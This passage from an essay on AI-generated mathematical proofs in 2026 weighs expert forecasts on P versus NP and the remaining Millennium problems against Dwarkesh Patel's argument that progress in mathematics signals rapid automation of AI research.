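AI's explanations lagged furthest behind its proofs. The day after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson reported that almost nobody yet understood any of the October proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for years and found much of the manuscript unclear. But Fortnow got a better-written version by asking Claude for one, and Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. The poor writing may therefore be due as much to the labs' priorities as to the limits of their models.

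### P versus NP

Fortnow illustrates the P versus NP problem with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, meaning that P ≠ NP.

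Aaronson had put the probability that P ≠ NP at 97%, but he lowered it to 95% after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that solving a well-known NP problem takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP raised his estimate only to 96%, so he treated them as slight evidence that P ≠ NP.

His other opinion, about when a proof will come, changed much more. On 24 November he wrote that it might come the next day or in a year and that nobody knew. The following day he felt in his "bones", for the first time, that a proof was not far off. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication had changed his mind. Aaronson was also struck by a proof, released the same evening, of the minimum number of steps for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. His forecast has no date or probability, so nobody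 can score it.

Fortnow disagrees, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) he predicts that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network, and he thinks people do not understand computation well enough to do that. He compares pointing language models at the problem to "many cavemen working together to get to the moon".

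A reader named Patrick replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. If so, Fortnow would need to be confident that people would not find a proof in hundreds of years. The Kepler conjecture might once have looked hopeless for the same reason, since a proof had to cover every way of stacking the balls, but Hales proved it with methods that did not exist when Kepler proposed it.

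The results of November weaken Fortnow's argument without refuting it. Matrix multiplication, the Fourier transform and the permanent all required ruling out every algorithm of a certain kind. But those algorithms only do arithmetic on the numbers they receive, whereas P ≠ NP concerns any program at all. There are also proven barriers to the most natural approaches, which Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, discusses:

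- Relativisation. Suppose that every program could consult a box that instantly answers certain questions. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that some boxes make P equal to NP and others make them different. An argument that would still work with any box therefore cannot settle the question. Simple diagonalisation is an argument of this kind.
- Natural proofs. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a common way of proving problems hard would also give a way to break strong codes. If such codes exist, that approach cannot prove P ≠ NP.
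- Algebrisation. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the barrier of relativisation to many arguments that also use algebra.

Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs escape the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalisation. He could not yet explain how they get past an algebraic version of relativisation. If specialists work that out, they will know much better whether the method could extend to P versus NP.

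Failed attempts so far are of little use for forecasting. OpenAI set its agents on every open Millennium problem in September, but moved them to Navier–Stokes after a couple of days. On 22 November the design-tool company Brilliant launched a public project in which AI agents work on P versus NP. After about 20 hours, 117 agents had produced 457 lemmas that Lean accepted. Maier points out that this does not show progress toward a solution, because true lemmas are easy to produce and nobody knows which ones a proof would need.

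Fortnow's "lifetime" seems too confident, given that he wrote a month earlier that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, and made an exception for this problem. But the evidence for a quick proof is mostly progress on easier versions. A sensible forecast would give substantial probability both to a proof within two years and to none for several decades.

### The other Millennium problems

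The Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills mass gap are also still open. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that a dinner companion asked him, the night before the Riemann announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one could no longer be sure.

Labs settled two of the six open Millennium problems in the 73 days from 8 September to 20 November. At that rate the remaining four would be settled by April 2027, but two events are too few to establish a trend, and the easiest problems are probably solved first. One of the October manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, so its model had not solved even that case.

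### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats mathematics as evidence about AI in general. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, the better part of a decade away or more. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, now expects it by 2030. The argument goes as follows:

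1. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem.
2. They did this through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields, without asking deep questions of their own.
3. AI research rewards these strengths even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, but a lab mostly wants a training method that works and can do without a theory of why.
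4. AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. It would then speed up its own improvement enough to overtake experts in other fields soon afterwards.

For example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it was published in 2017, because many of the ideas were already available. Patel also offers evidence that AI is speeding up the labs' work. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

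This reasoning answers Ord's objection about deep questions fairly well, at least for AI research, but it is weaker on the resources needed to check ideas. Lean can test a proof with little computation and give a definite answer. A lab can test a training method only by training a model, and a small experiment may not show how the method will behave at full scale. Having many more ideas helps less if the lab has only enough computing power to try some of them. Doubling the speed of progress is impressive, but much less dramatic than what happened in mathematics.

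The step from AI research to every other field is more doubtful. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that AI could become far better than people at mathematics while most work stays largely unchanged. The essay takes OpenAI's forecast that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years and extends it for another four, but even this optimistic projection reaches only about 1% of the world economy by 2033. The essay acknowledges that revenue is an imperfect measure, because AI companies capture only part of the value they create. A sudden jump in ability would also break the trend.

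In June, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed the related problem that real-world tasks do not fit the kind of training that worked for mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that a model such as GPT-6 could already automate all office work. The forecast therefore depends on AI research producing systems without these weaknesses, and progress on stated problems in mathematics is only indirect evidence that it will.

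Other people who follow AI closely disagree about the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded in late November, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but he does not expect full automation until about 2040.
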